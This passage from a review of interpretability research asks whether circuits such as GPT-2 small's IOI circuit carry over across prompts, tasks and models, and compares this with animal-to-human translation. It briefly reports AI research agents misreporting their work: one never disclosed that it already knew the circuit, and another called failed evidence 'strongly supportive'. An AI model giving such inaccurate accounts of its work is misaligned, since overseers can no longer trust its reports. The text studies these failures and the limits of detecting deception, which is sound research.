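| Compact circuits among them | 100 | 500 |
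| Correct successes | 80 | 400 |
| False successes | 45 | 25 |
| Successes that are correct | 64% | 94% |
| Share of compact circuits that the formula gives | 10% | 50% |

The individual papers are now more reliable, but they are a worse guide to behaviours in general, because the formula gives 50% even if researchers publish every failure. Better tests would not help, since the error comes from which behaviours researchers choose to study. Similarly, researchers cannot learn how likely deception is to have a circuit by checking the IOI circuit more carefully.

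Statisticians faced a similar problem when they began to survey part of a population instead of all of it. *Representativeness in Statistics, Politics, and Machine Learning* (Chasalow and Levy, 2021) describes two solutions, random selection and purposive selection. In purposive selection, researchers choose people using something they already know. For instance, to estimate the average length of people's right arms, they could measure the right arms of people whose left arms are closest to the average length. This works because a person's arms are nearly the same length.

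Neither solution is easy to apply to language models. Researchers can't sample a model's behaviours at random because nobody has a complete list of them. To select purposively, they would need to know which outward features of a behaviour go with which kinds of mechanism. They have some guesses, but so far they have mostly used them to find easy cases.

### How IOI became a standard

Wang and colleagues acknowledged that they chose IOI largely because it is a crisp, algorithmic task. They expected a task with distinct steps to produce a circuit with distinct parts. They warned that it was probably unrepresentative, both of how hard interpretability is in general and of the behaviours that people most want to understand. They suspected that most behaviours of language models come from many rough rules spread across the network. If they are right, most other behaviours lack the distinct steps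 that made IOI attractive to study.

"Interpretability in the Wild" studied a general language model rather than a toy model, which would have been easier, so that its lessons would be more likely to apply to larger models. Within that limit, IOI was about as convenient as a task could be. The answer is one token, matching sentences for patching are easy to produce, and the task works in GPT-2 small, which is free to download and small enough for a researcher to test every head.

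The task gained another advantage once Wang and colleagues had published its circuit, because anyone who invents an automatic method for finding circuits needs a known one to check it against. *MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025) describes IOI as one of the most studied tasks in the field and notes that even small models do it well.

*Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (Haklay, Prakash and colleagues, 2026) collects six published circuit analyses that explain what the components do and sort those components into groups. Two of the six concern IOI, one in GPT-2 small and the other in Pythia-160M, a model of similar size. The other four cover greater-than, acronyms, the colours of objects, and keeping track of which box contains what. Four of the six analyses used a GPT-2 model, and the largest model in the set has 7 billion parameters. The collection was meant to supply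 test cases rather than a census, so these proportions may not hold for the whole literature.

MIB is a benchmark, a shared set of tasks and scores for comparing interpretability methods. Mueller and colleagues included IOI and arithmetic because researchers had studied them extensively. They added two sets of multiple-choice questions, one about the colours of objects and one from school science, because researchers had hardly studied them. They explained that working on the same tasks can lead to "hill-climbing on narrow distributions", which is essentially McCarthy's worry about chess. Researchers can keep improving their methods on one kind of input without knowing whether the methods have improved on any other.

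The benchmark also shows how the choice of model restricts the choice of tasks. GPT-2 small produces the right name in 92% of the IOI sentences but gets no more than 9% on any of the other tasks. Llama-3.1 8B, a newer and much larger model, gets between 79% and 95% on those tasks but only 69% on IOI. GPT-2 small can't answer science questions, so researchers can't use it to study how models do so. Mueller and colleagues caution that GPT-2 small may also rely on qualitatively different mechanisms from larger models. It seems an unpromising place to look for strategic deception, which requires much more ability than answering a simple question about the colour of a box.

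### When the model already knows the answer

Researchers have recently also used IOI to test AI agents that do interpretability research. Haklay and colleagues built an agent from Claude Opus 4.1, a 2025 model from Anthropic, and gave it the components of the six published circuits. The agent designed experiments to work out what each component did. A second model, GPT-5, then judged whether the agent's explanations matched those of the human researchers.

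The agent did fairly well, but Claude could already describe most of the IOI circuit without running any experiments. When the researchers asked it directly, it listed the types of head and their exact positions, though it gave five duplicate-token heads where Wang and colleagues had found three. GPT-5 also showed signs of knowing the circuit. During the experiments, Claude had not mentioned that it recognised the task.

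To see how much the agent relied on memory, Haklay and colleagues mixed its experimental results with scrambled ones. Its accuracy hardly changed at first, but dropped substantially once more than 70% of the results were scrambled. An agent that was only reciting a remembered answer would have been unaffected. The high accuracy at lower noise levels is harder to interpret, because the agent could have been remembering the answer or recovering it from the partly scrambled data.

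*The Story is Not the Science* (Bai, Baumgartner and colleagues, 2026) describes a clearer failure. An AI agent asked to replicate the IOI result reported that the evidence "strongly supports" the hypothesis. But the circuit it tested retained −4.2% of the model's performance, meaning that on average it slightly favoured the wrong name. The original circuit retained 87%. Bai and colleagues suspect that the agent had memorised the published conclusion.

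The published answers are not always reliable either. Earlier researchers had labelled one head in the Pythia circuit a previous-token head, but when Haklay and colleagues tested it on 150 ordinary texts, the previous token received the most attention only 42% of the time. An agent graded against the published label would lose marks for describing this head more accurately.

### A published failure rate

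Circuit research has no public lists of hits like those Richardson and colleagues compared with abstracts. A researcher who looks for a circuit and gives up usually leaves no record. Lindsey and colleagues are an exception, since they estimated that attribution graphs gave them satisfying insight into Claude 3.5 Haiku on about a quarter of prompts.

This figure is useful, but it doesn't measure the share of the model's behaviours that researchers can explain, because the researchers chose the prompts and judged for themselves which results were satisfying. They also say that even in the successful cases they captured only a small fraction of the mechanisms at work. In their study of rhyming poems, for example, they found features for a planned rhyme in about half. In the other half, the model may not have planned ahead, or the method may have missed the plan.

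Lindsey and colleagues describe their published examples as "undoubtedly a biased sample", shaped by the limits of their tools, and present them as existence proofs, which is a fair use of selected cases. One well-tested example is enough to show that a model can plan a rhyme in advance, however many prompts the researchers discarded, but not how often the model does so. The method's failures also greatly weaken any attempt to show that something is absent. If researchers used the method to look for hidden deception and found none, Lindsey and colleagues think this should reduce concern only very modestly, because the method could easily have missed the deception.

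### Should researchers share the same cases?

There are good reasons to keep studying some shared cases, such as IOI, rather than moving entirely to new tasks. Much of what we know about the weaknesses of the IOI circuit, including the failures with Lisa and Katie and with "the keys", comes from people who went back to it. Nobody would have found these weaknesses if every paper had studied a different task.

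Shared cases also make it possible to compare methods. Sparse autoencoders, a popular tool for splitting activations into features, have produced many attractive examples. But when Mueller and colleagues tested them on the tasks in MIB, the features were no better than ordinary neurons at locating the variables the model was using. A researcher who picked examples by hand might never have discovered this. Sharkey and colleagues likewise see standard systems and benchmarks as ways to check whether an explanation is right. But they also list work on a broader range of models as an open problem. By their definition, understanding a network should help people predict its behaviour even on arbitrary inputs, and success on one standard sentence falls far short of that.

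Experience with laboratory animals suggests that researchers should be cautious about standardization. Macrì and Richter describe how researchers use inbred strains, identical cages and fixed procedures to reduce the variation between animals. This makes an effect easier to detect, but doesn't show whether it holds under other conditions. Macrì and Richter recommend observing a result in more than one species or strain, and with more than one kind of test, before applying it to humans. The 15 sentence templates in the IOI study have the same advantage and drawback as standardized animal experiments.

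A shared case is useful for comparing methods and finding their faults, but a claim about language models in general needs evidence from several different cases. MIB partly provides both. Its secret test set uses names and objects absent from the public one, which guards against methods that work only on particular words, and its multiple-choice questions go beyond the familiar tasks. But every task in it has a short correct answer that a computer can check, so it does not cover open-ended tasks such as reviewing a poem.

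## Whether circuits recur across prompts, tasks and models

Evidence from several cases only helps if researchers can tell when the same mechanism is at work in them. They can't rely on a head's number to identify the mechanism, because if OpenAI had retrained GPT-2 small from different random weights, a head other than 9.9 might have learned to copy names.

### What counts as the same circuit

Trott (2025), in *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research*, lists five ways in which circuits in two models can correspond:

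- Function: the components do the same job.
- Position: they occur at a similar depth, such as the middle layers.
- Development: they form at a similar point in training.
- Relations: they interact with other components in the same way, as when an induction head relies on a previous-token head.
- Configuration: they have a similar geometric structure in the weights or activations.

Trott thinks function is probably the only one of these that two circuits must share to count as doing the same thing. The others help show how deep the similarity goes.

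Trott compared where and when previous-token heads form in Pythia, a family of open models saved at many stages of training. The study covered four sizes, from 14 million to 410 million parameters, with nine random seeds for each size. Strong attention to the previous token appeared after about 1,000 training steps, or 2 billion tokens, at every size. A single curve based only on the training step explained 95% of the variation across all the models. The position of the heads varied much more. In the smallest model, they tended to form in layer 3 for some seeds and in layer 4 for others.

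This was close to the easiest possible test, as Trott acknowledges. The models had the same basic design and training data, and attending to the previous token is useful for almost any text. Trott also measured only where the heads attended, not how they affected the output, so the result is little evidence of what the heads do.

We can't infer from behaviour alone that a circuit recurs across prompts, tasks or models. In a classic neuroscience study, Prinz, Bucher and Marder (2004) simulated over 20 million versions of a small network of neurons that produces a rhythm in the stomachs of crabs and lobsters. They varied the connection strengths and the neurons' properties, and found that very different combinations could produce almost exactly the same rhythm. Biologists call this degeneracy. Two language models that both answer "Mary", or that both flatter their users, could likewise do so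 using different circuits.

### New prompts

The smallest change to the original IOI experiment is to use the same model, GPT-2 small, with a different sentence. Wang and colleagues had already found that the model makes more mistakes when "Mary" appears twice. Nainani, Vaidyanathan and colleagues (2024), in *Adaptive Circuit Behavior and Generalization in Mechanistic Interpretability*, tested the circuit itself on such sentences. In one version, they inserted "Mary was happy" between the trip to the store and the gift, so that both names occur twice and a procedure that suppresses repeated names has no name left to output. In another version, "Mary" occurs three times, so a procedure that suppresses the most repeated name should choose "John".

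The circuit did well on both versions, and even outperformed the full model:

| Mentions of "Mary" | Score gap, full model | Score gap, circuit alone | Circuit ÷ model |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | 3.48 | 3.12 | 0.90 |
| Two | 2.12 | 2.72 | 1.29 |
| Three | 1.23 | 3.17 | 2.59 |

This was a side effect of ablating everything outside the circuit. In the original sentences only "John" is repeated, so the circuit includes the connections that detect the second "John" and leaves out the equivalent connections for other words. On the new sentences, the isolated circuit therefore doesn't detect that "Mary" is repeated too. In the full model, one of the S-inhibition heads divides its attention between the second "Mary" and the second "John", but in the isolated circuit it attends mainly to "John", which leads to the right answer. Nainani and colleagues call this "S2 Hacking", after the second mention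 of the subject.

They then searched for new circuits on the longer sentences. These contained every head in the original circuit and shared 92% and 85% of its connections. The differences came from connections for the extra words. So the components carried over very well, but the usual description of the algorithm did not. It predicts that the model will fail on sentences that mention "Mary" twice, yet the model prefers the right name about 89% of the time.

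Rai, Geva and Yao (2026), in *Data-Driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, made a wider range of changes and got less encouraging results. They used GPT-2 small, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, and wrote 32 variants of four tasks: IOI, addition, completing a repeated sequence, and entity binding (tracking which box contains which object, for example). Some variants added a third person, turned an active sentence into a passive one, or replaced names with single letters. For each variant, they found a circuit consisting of the most important 5% of connections and tested it on related variants of the same task. They counted a transfer as a failure if the circuit did worse than the new variant's own circuit by more than measurement noise.

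| Task | Transfers both ways | One way only | Neither way |
|---|---|---|---|
| IOI | 3 | 14 | 4 |
| Entity binding | 28 | 70 | 3 |
| Addition | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| Repeated sequences | 9 | 0 | 0 |
| All pairs | 43 | 86 | 7 |

The 86 one-way results don't necessarily mean that the model uses different mechanisms. A circuit for sentences with three people may contain everything needed for sentences with two, plus something extra. The seven pairs that failed in both directions are stronger evidence of different mechanisms, and four of them involve IOI. Repeated sequences, the task that induction heads perform, transferred every time. This fits Trott's suggestion that induction heads are good candidates for generalisation because their job is closely tied to predicting the next token.

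In entity-binding tasks, circuits can change gradually with the position of the object being asked about. In Qwen2.5-7B, the circuit for questions about the first object in a list had a faithfulness of 0.93 on those questions (1 matches the full model), but only 0.27 on questions about the eighth object. Circuits for neighbouring positions shared 60–76% of their connections, while those for the first and eighth shared 41%.

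Across the whole experiment, though, the share of connections two circuits had in common was a poor predictor of whether one could do the other's job. The median overlap was 54% for pairs that transferred both ways, 55% for pairs that transferred only one way, and 45% for pairs that failed both ways.

A standard search would miss these differences because it averages over examples and returns a single circuit. Rai and colleagues showed this by mixing addition problems with entity-binding questions. In Llama-3.1-8B, the addition circuit had a faithfulness of −0.17 on entity binding, and the entity-binding circuit scored only 0.12 on addition. A circuit found on the mixture scored 0.92 and 0.70 on the two tasks, at least as good as the separate circuits on their own tasks. Nearly all its connections were also in one or both of the separate circuits. Researchers who saw only the high scores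 might have mistaken it for a shared mechanism.

### Other tasks

Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick (2023), in *Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models*, found that different tasks can share circuit components. This matters because if every task had its own circuit, mapping them all would produce something as complicated as the original model. They compared IOI with a question about coloured objects. The prompt describes, say, a blue pencil, a black necklace and a yellow lighter, and asks for the colour of the pencil. GPT-2 small is poor at this, so they used GPT-2 medium, which has about three times as many parameters.

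"Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models" reproduced the indirect object identification (IOI) circuit from GPT-2 small in the larger GPT-2 medium. All the main types of attention head were present, but the negative mover head behaved differently. In GPT-2 small, negative mover heads lower the score of the correct name. The one in GPT-2 medium attended to the repeated name and lowered its score instead, which helps with the task because the repeated name is the wrong answer.

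Of the 32 heads that were important for either IOI or the coloured-objects task, 25 were important for both. In the coloured-objects circuit, duplicate-token and induction heads detect that "pencil" occurs twice, and mover heads copy a colour to the output. The circuits differ in the step between these. IOI uses inhibition heads to steer the mover heads away from the repeated name, while the coloured-objects circuit uses three "content gatherer" heads to collect information from the question and direct the mover heads towards the right colour. Blocking these three heads from attending to the question reduced accuracy to 35%, about the same as choosing one of the three colours at random.

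GPT-2 medium answered 49.6% of the coloured-objects questions correctly, although it always chose one of the three colours on the table. The inhibition heads were active but spread their attention over all the colours. Merullo and colleagues therefore forced these heads and the negative mover head to attend to the two wrong colours. Accuracy rose to 93.7% with no new mistakes, and the mover heads attended less to the wrong colours, as expected from the IOI circuit.

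This is a rare case in which a circuit from one task led to a successful prediction about another. It shows that the later heads respond to inhibition in the same way whether the options are names or colours. It doesn't show that GPT-2 medium could almost do the task already, because the researchers supplied the information about which colours were wrong. Both tasks involve choosing one item from a short list in the prompt, so they were good candidates for sharing a mechanism. By contrast, Merullo and colleagues point out that the circuits for IOI and greater-than in GPT-2 small have essentially nothing in common.

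### Several circuits for one behaviour

Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, challenge the assumption we have made so far that each prompt has one circuit to find. They searched GPT-2 small for a set of connections that could do IOI on its own, with every other connection set to zero. They then searched for a second set, with a penalty for reusing connections from the first. With either set, the model produced the right name every time. The sets had 1,158 and 1,289 connections and shared only 96, or 4.1% of the distinct connections across both.

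The penalty explains only part of the difference. Twenty runs of the search without the penalty, each from a different random starting point, produced 6,560 distinct connections in total, of which only 20 appeared in every run. Other tasks and other search methods also produced circuits that worked well but overlapped little.

Chen and colleagues conclude that many different mechanisms for the task are active in the model at once, which would go well beyond the backup heads that Wang and colleagues described. But their main evidence is that each set of connections can do the task alone, which doesn't establish that the full model relies on it. The search removes about 96% of the connections and adjusts the selection until what remains gives the right answer, so it may assemble a method that has little influence when the rest of the model is running.

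Their smallest example is a circuit with three connections that gets 86.7% of IOI sentences right. The connections run from the input to the first MLP, then to head 10.7, then to the output. Head 10.7 is one of the negative name movers, which lower the scores of names they attend to. It receives information about which words are present but no input for computing its queries and keys, so it probably attends to all the words about equally. "John" occurs twice and "Mary" once, so the head would lower the score of "John" more. If this is right, the circuit works by penalising the more frequent name. That is enough for the standard sentences, but it would not favour "Mary" when both names occur twice.

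The amount of overlap also depends on what researchers require a circuit to reproduce. Stricter requirements rule out some alternative circuits, but far from all. When IOI circuits found with Edge Pruning only had to get the task right, the least similar pair shared 6% of their connections. When they had to match the full model's probabilities for every possible next token, every pair shared at least 34%.

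*Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs* (Shi, Beltran-Velez et al., 2024) applied three strict statistical tests to circuits. An ideal circuit should be as likely to outperform the full model as to underperform it, removing it should leave nothing related to the model's performance on the task, and it should contain no unnecessary connections. Two circuits built into networks by hand passed all three tests. An induction circuit passed two, and the circuits for IOI and greater-than passed none. These standards are demanding, and the published circuits were still far from random collections of parts. Removing 20% of the connections from two of the circuits found in trained models had little effect, which suggests that the published boundaries are partly arbitrary.

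Faithfulness scores can mislead researchers choosing between circuits. In *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?*, Geng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) compared pairs of equal-sized circuits found by automatic methods. In 13.2% to 24.4% of pairs, depending on the method, the circuit with the better faithfulness score was worse at reproducing the model's answers on new prompts. Replacing the activity outside a circuit changes the inputs to the parts inside it, so a circuit can score well because it suits these artificial conditions. In 96 of 100 cases chosen for close study, the researchers corrected the ranking by restoring some of the model's original signals. S2 Hacking looks like another form of this problem.

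We should therefore treat the exact transfer rates with caution, including the 43 out of 136 that Rai and colleagues report. A circuit may fail on a new prompt because the model has switched to another mechanism, or because the test disrupts the circuit more on that prompt. However, Geng and colleagues found that the IOI circuit gives the same answer as the full model on 99% of new sentences of the standard kind, so it is not simply an artefact.

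### Other models

Circuits seem to recur fairly consistently within one family of models. Tigges and colleagues (2024) followed several circuits through the training of Pythia models with between 70 million and 2.8 billion parameters. The components for each task formed at similar points in training across model sizes. Individual heads sometimes lost a function and others took it over, but the overall algorithm stayed the same. Because the Pythia models share training data and have a similar design, these results are weaker evidence about models from different developers.

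Lieberum and colleagues (2023) applied circuit analysis to a much larger model, DeepMind's 70-billion-parameter Chinchilla, to study how it gives the letter of the right answer to a multiple-choice question. Patching still worked at this scale and identified a small set of important heads and MLPs. The researchers proposed that some of the heads pick out an answer by its place in the list, such as the third option. This explained the heads' behaviour on ordinary questions, but only partly when random letters replaced A, B, C and D. Some of the heads' roles may recur in other models, since Merullo and colleagues took the name "content gatherer" from this work for heads in GPT-2 medium that they describe as qualitatively similar.

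*Pattern Selectivity is Not Task-Causal Structure* (Xu, 2026) reports a larger difference between models from separate developers. Xu looked for the main types of IOI head in three models with about a billion active parameters each, then removed them one type at a time. In Pythia 1B, accuracy fell most when previous-token heads were removed (82 percentage points). In OLMo 1B, it fell most without S-inhibition heads (32 points), and in OLMoE 1B-7B, without name movers (18 points). If this is correct, the models differ in which types of head affect accuracy most as well as in where those heads are.

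Xu also tested GPT-2 small, which preferred the right name in only 57% of sentences and ranked it first in 13%. On similar sentences, Wang and colleagues found that the model preferred the right name 99.3% of the time, and *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* found that it ranked that name first 79.7% of the time. Gaps this large suggest a fault in Xu's set-up. Xu's results for the three larger models look more normal, with the right name preferred almost every time, but they need replication before anyone relies on them.

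We can also ask whether a toy model learns the same solution as a general language model. Adhikari (2025), in *Emergence of Minimal Circuits for Indirect Object Identification in Attention-Only Transformers*, reduced IOI to sequences like "John Mary John", after which the model should output "Mary". A network with one layer, two attention heads and no MLPs learned to do this perfectly. One head adds together the two names from the start of the sequence. The other contributes approximately the right name minus the wrong one, so that their outputs combine as

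(right + wrong) + (right − wrong) = 2 × right

In the toy model, the wrong name cancels out, whereas GPT-2 small passes information through a series of heads in different layers. Wang and colleagues needed 26 heads to describe this process. Adhikari suggests that training on many tasks at once may make circuits more complicated than a single task requires. The toy model also had a much easier problem. There were only six names and 60 possible sequences, and it saw all of them at every training step, so its perfect score doesn't show that it could handle a new sequence. Its mechanism is one way a transformer can do IOI, but it is not how GPT-2 small does it.

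### Addition, from toy models to Claude

Addition is the best example for tracing a mechanism across models, because researchers have studied it in everything from one-layer networks to commercial models. Nanda and colleagues found that a toy model adds numbers by rotation, like the hands of a clock. *The Clock and the Pizza* (Zhong et al., 2023) showed that similar networks can learn a different method for the same sums.

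The Clock method multiplies sines and cosines to find the combined angle of the two numbers. The Pizza method starts by averaging their positions on the circle:

½(cos wa + cos wb, sin wa + sin wb) = cos(w(a−b)/2) × (cos(w(a+b)/2), sin(w(a+b)/2))

In the earlier example of 9 + 5 on a 12-hour clock, 9 is at (0, −1) and 5 is at (−0.87, 0.5). Their average is (−0.43, −0.25), which points towards 7 o'clock, at 210°. Doubling that angle gives 420°, equivalent to 60°, or 2 o'clock. Other pairs with the same answer, such as 1 + 1, have averages that point towards either 1 o'clock or 7 o'clock, so they all fall on one line through the centre. The network only has to identify which line the average is on.

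The Pizza method fails when the two numbers are on opposite sides of the circle. On a clock, for example, the average of 3 and 9 is the centre, which lies on every line. The factor cos(w(a−b)/2) in the formula is zero for such pairs. A network can get round this by using several circles of different frequencies, because numbers that are opposite on one circle are usually not opposite on another. Zhong and colleagues found networks with several imperfect copies of the Pizza method working in parallel. They also found that small changes to a network's width or the strength of its attention could cause a sudden switch between Clock and Pizza. It makes sense that attention would matter, because a head that attends equally to both numbers automatically computes their average.

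*Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* argues that the Clock and Pizza algorithms are versions of a single algorithm. It compares both to the Chinese remainder theorem, which identifies a number from its remainders. For instance, 10 is the only number from 0 to 11 that leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by 3 and a remainder of 2 when divided by 4. In a Pizza network that adds numbers modulo 59, one group of neurons has a frequency of 15. If a neuron in this group responds strongly to a number, it also responds to the numbers 4 above and 4 below it, because 59/15 is about 4. This is roughly like detecting a remainder after division by 4. Other groups use different spacings, and only the right answer gets strong support from all the groups. The paper found the same pattern in a Clock network.

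Whether the networks use "the same algorithm" therefore depends on how much detail the description includes. The more abstract description covers both networks, but it leaves out the blind spot for opposite numbers, which is the kind of detail someone would need to predict where a network might make mistakes.

Ordinary addition of multi-digit numbers involves carrying. According to *Clustering and Alignment* (2024), Quirke and Barez found that transformers split such sums into parallel streams, one per digit, and use different algorithms for different digit positions.

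Researchers have proposed at least three accounts of how general language models do arithmetic. *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition* (Kantamneni and Tegmark, 2025) found that several models represent numbers on a helix, which combines circles with a straight line for overall size. The paper argues that the models add by rotating positions on the helix, much as in the Clock method. *Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (Nikankin and colleagues, 2024) instead describes a "bag of heuristics", in which many neurons each respond to a simple pattern, such as an answer within a certain range, and their combined effect usually favours the right number. Lindsey and colleagues found parallel paths in Claude 3.5 Haiku. For 36 + 59, one path estimates the size of the answer while another works out the last digit. The second path uses features that work like entries in a lookup table, including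 one that responds when one number ends in 6 and the other in 9, and promotes answers ending in 5.

These accounts are more compatible than they sound. A feature for "ends in 5" is periodic, since it is active for 5, 15, 25 and so on, and a position on a circle with ten steps contains the same information. The straight part of the helix could similarly supply the estimate of size. The same computation might therefore look like a collection of rules in single neurons and like a rotation in the whole representation. The accounts still differ on whether the answers come from one general procedure or from many partial rules that happen to add up to them. This matters for predicting errors, because a collection of rules might not cover particular pairs of numbers.

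Work on toy models did anticipate that representing numbers as positions on circles would be useful in much larger models. It did not anticipate the separate estimate of a sum's size, because sums in modular addition wrap around like hours on a clock, and a network trained only on that task has no use for such an estimate.

### Do induction heads explain in-context learning?

Olsson and colleagues proposed that a mechanism found in two-layer toy models was responsible for most in-context learning in large models. Yin and Steinhardt (2025), in *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, tested this claim in 12 models with 70 million to 7 billion parameters.

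Olsson and colleagues used "in-context learning" to mean better prediction of later tokens, but most researchers use it to mean few-shot learning, in which a model picks up a task from a few examples in the prompt. Given "hot, cold; big, small; tall", the model should continue with "short". Simple induction can't do this because neither "tall" nor "short" occurs earlier in the prompt, so there is nothing to copy.

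Other researchers had already found a different type of head that seems suited to few-shot learning, one that produces a function vector (FV), a pattern of activations that represents a task such as "give the opposite". To find FV heads, Yin and Steinhardt took each head's average output on prompts for a task and inserted it into prompts where the example answers had been shuffled. The more this raised the probability of the right answer, the higher the head's FV score. They identified induction heads in the usual way, from their attention patterns.

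Induction heads and function vector (FV) heads are largely separate. In seven of the 12 models, the top 2% of induction heads and the top 2% of FV heads did not overlap. But FV heads typically scored higher on induction than 90–95% of all heads, so removing many induction heads also removes some FV heads. Earlier experiments did not account for this.

Yin and Steinhardt therefore removed induction heads while keeping the top FV heads, and vice versa. They measured accuracy on 19 tasks, with ten examples in each prompt. In models with over a billion parameters, removing induction heads reduced accuracy about as little as removing random heads did, while removing FV heads reduced it greatly. In the smallest model, the two types mattered about equally. But on the measure that Olsson and colleagues had used, induction heads mattered more than FV heads in models with more than 345 million parameters,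 although the difference shrank as the models grew.

The comparison slightly favours FV heads, because the researchers selected them by their effect on few-shot tasks and selected induction heads only by their attention patterns. Using different tasks for selection and testing reduces this advantage but does not remove it. Still, the advantage would not explain why removing induction heads had so little effect.

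Induction heads may still contribute indirectly to few-shot learning. In the Pythia models, they formed at around step 1,000 of 143,000, and few-shot accuracy began to improve at about the same time. FV heads appeared at around step 16,000. Many of them had behaved like induction heads earlier in training and gradually stopped, but no head changed in the opposite direction. Yin and Steinhardt suggest that induction may be a stepping stone to the more complex FV mechanism. They have not tested this by preventing induction heads from forming.

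The original observations about induction heads have therefore held up much better than the broad conclusion. These heads exist in larger models and help predict later tokens. But for few-shot learning, which is what most people would take "in-context learning" to mean, induction heads were about as important as another mechanism in a small model and became far less important in larger ones. Studying only small models would not have revealed this change.

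### Components, algorithms and principles

The same components recur only within a single model. There is good evidence that they do so across tasks, at least related ones, since the same heads in GPT-2 medium copy both names and colours. Between models, researchers can expect at most to find heads with the same role, and they have to search for them again each time. Simple roles that help with almost any text, such as attending to the previous token, recur most reliably.

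The evidence that algorithms recur is mixed. The IOI algorithm recurs in GPT-2 medium, and part of it recurs in the coloured-objects task. But a toy model learned a different way to do IOI, and changing a sentence can make the usual description of the algorithm inaccurate even when the heads stay the same. Whether an algorithm recurs seems to depend at least as much on similar training as on similar behaviour. This makes it harder to find a known algorithm behind deception in a frontier model, because the models in which researchers have worked out complete algorithms are mostly small and differ from it in training and ability.

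General principles have carried over furthest. Circular representations of numbers occur in one-layer networks and in models with billions of parameters, and researchers have found redundancy almost everywhere they have looked for it. These principles help researchers decide what to look for, but a researcher who knows that a model represents numbers on circles still has to find out which heads to patch and which sums the model will get wrong.

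## When findings in animals held in humans and when they failed

Biologists have drawn conclusions about humans from other animals for more than a century, and doctors have tried many of the resulting treatments on patients. The results show which findings held in humans and, in some cases, why others did not. Interpretability researchers do not yet have a comparable record of how often a circuit found in a small model led to a correct conclusion about deception in a large one.

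### Exemplars and surrogates

The biologist Jessica Bolker distinguished two ways of using a laboratory animal in "Exemplary and Surrogate Models" (2009). An exemplar represents a wide class, as when a geneticist breeds fruit flies to learn how inheritance works in animals generally. A surrogate stands in for one target that is hard to study directly, as when researchers use a rat with a blocked artery in place of a stroke patient. An exemplar only has to share the mechanism in question with the rest of its class, while a surrogate has to resemble its target in every respect that could change the result, which may include seemingly incidental ones such as age.

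In "What's So Special about Model Organisms?" (2011), Rachel Ankeny and Sabina Leonelli similarly ask which phenomena an animal represents and how many other species the results should apply to. They reserve the term "model organism" for species such as the fruit fly and don't extend it to animals that are merely convenient for one experiment. Researchers study model organisms as whole organisms, using shared strains and databases, and hope to learn about many other species.

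Wang and colleagues used the IOI task mostly as an exemplar, to see whether anyone could explain how a language model performs a task. Someone who uses their circuit to predict how a frontier model deceives people is treating it as a surrogate, which requires the circuit to resemble the frontier model's mechanism much more closely.

### Nerves, dying cells and infections

Alan Hodgkin and Andrew Huxley worked out how nerves conduct impulses by studying a nerve fibre from the squid. It can be up to a millimetre thick, wide enough to hold an electrode. They held the voltage across the fibre's membrane at chosen levels and measured the current that flowed. In 1952 they described this current as

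I = C dV/dt + g_Na m³h (V − V_Na) + g_K n⁴ (V − V_K) + g_L (V − V_L)

The first term is the current that charges the membrane, and the others are the sodium current, the potassium current and a small leak. Each g is a maximum conductance, and each current stops when the voltage V reaches that current's balance point (V_Na, V_K or V_L). m, h and n vary between 0 and 1 as the voltage changes. When the voltage rises, m increases quickly, so sodium flows in and raises the voltage further. More slowly, h falls, which shuts off the sodium, and n rises, which lets potassium out and brings the voltage back down. The equations predicted that an impulse would travel at 18.8 metres per second, and the measured speed was 21.2.

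Human nerves also use sodium channels that open when the voltage rises and then shut off, and equations of the same form describe them with different constants. But many human fibres have an insulating sheath, and the impulse jumps between gaps in it. Experiments on rabbits suggest that potassium channels do little to end the impulse at these gaps. The general principle and the role of sodium channels therefore held in humans, but the role of potassium channels seems not to have held in these fibres.

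Findings about cell death in the roundworm *C. elegans* also held in humans. The developing worm forms 1,090 cells, of which the same 131 always die. Robert Horvitz and colleagues identified mutant worms in which these cells survived, and others in which too many cells died. They found that the gene *ced-3* kills the cells, *ced-4* activates *ced-3*, and *ced-9* inhibits *ced-4*. Humans have counterparts of all three genes. The counterpart of *ced-9* is BCL2, which researchers had already discovered in human lymphomas, where it keeps cancer cells alive.

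David Vaux and colleagues put the human BCL2 gene into worms in 1992, and fewer of the worms' cells died. This is much better evidence than a resemblance between two DNA sequences, because it shows that the human gene can prevent cell death in the worm. But the worm's own version of BCL2, CED-9, binds the protein CED-4 directly, whereas human BCL2 mostly acts on mitochondria, stopping them from releasing a protein that would activate the human counterpart of CED-4.

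The third example is the fruit fly gene *Toll*, which biologists first knew for its role in giving the embryo a back and a belly. In 1996, Bruno Lemaitre, Jules Hoffmann and colleagues found that adult flies without a working *Toll* died of fungal infections. The next year, Ruslan Medzhitov, Paula Preston-Hurlburt and Charles Janeway reported a human relative of *Toll* that switches on immune genes in human cells. Bruce Beutler's group then showed that the same gene, now called TLR4, lets mice respond to endotoxin, a substance in the outer membrane of many bacteria. The fly's Toll responds to one of the fly's own proteins, which other molecules activate when they recognise an infection, rather than to microbes directly. The similarity between flies and mammals is mainly in the chain of signals inside the cell.

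All three mechanisms probably date back to a common ancestor that lived over 500 million years ago, so researchers had reason to expect them in humans. They still checked in each case. They used the animal results to choose which human genes and channels to examine, then found what had changed through experiments on human genes, human cells or other mammals.

Knowing the mechanism did not guarantee an effective treatment. Blocking TLR4 looked like a promising way to treat sepsis, in which the response to an infection damages the patient's own organs. Opal and colleagues (2013) tested eritoran, a drug that blocks TLR4, in almost 2,000 patients with severe sepsis. Within 28 days, 28.1% of those given eritoran had died, compared with 26.9% of those given a placebo.

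### How often treatments carry over

To measure how often treatments reach patients, Ineichen, Furrer and colleagues (2024), in *Analysis of animal-to-human translation*, used 122 systematic reviews to identify 367 treatments that researchers had tested in animals, for 54 diseases. Of these, 45% had reached a human study of any kind, 36% a randomised trial and 4% regulatory approval. The figures are slightly higher for the 281 treatments whose first animal study was at least ten years old:

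| Field | Treatments | Any human study | Randomised trial | Approval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 281 | 50% | 40% | 5% |
| Circulatory diseases, including stroke | 166 | 34% | 29% | 1% |
| Mental health | 16 | 50% | 31% | 0% |
| Musculoskeletal diseases | 13 | 100% | 62% | 15% |
| Cancer | 15 | 73% | 47% | 20% |

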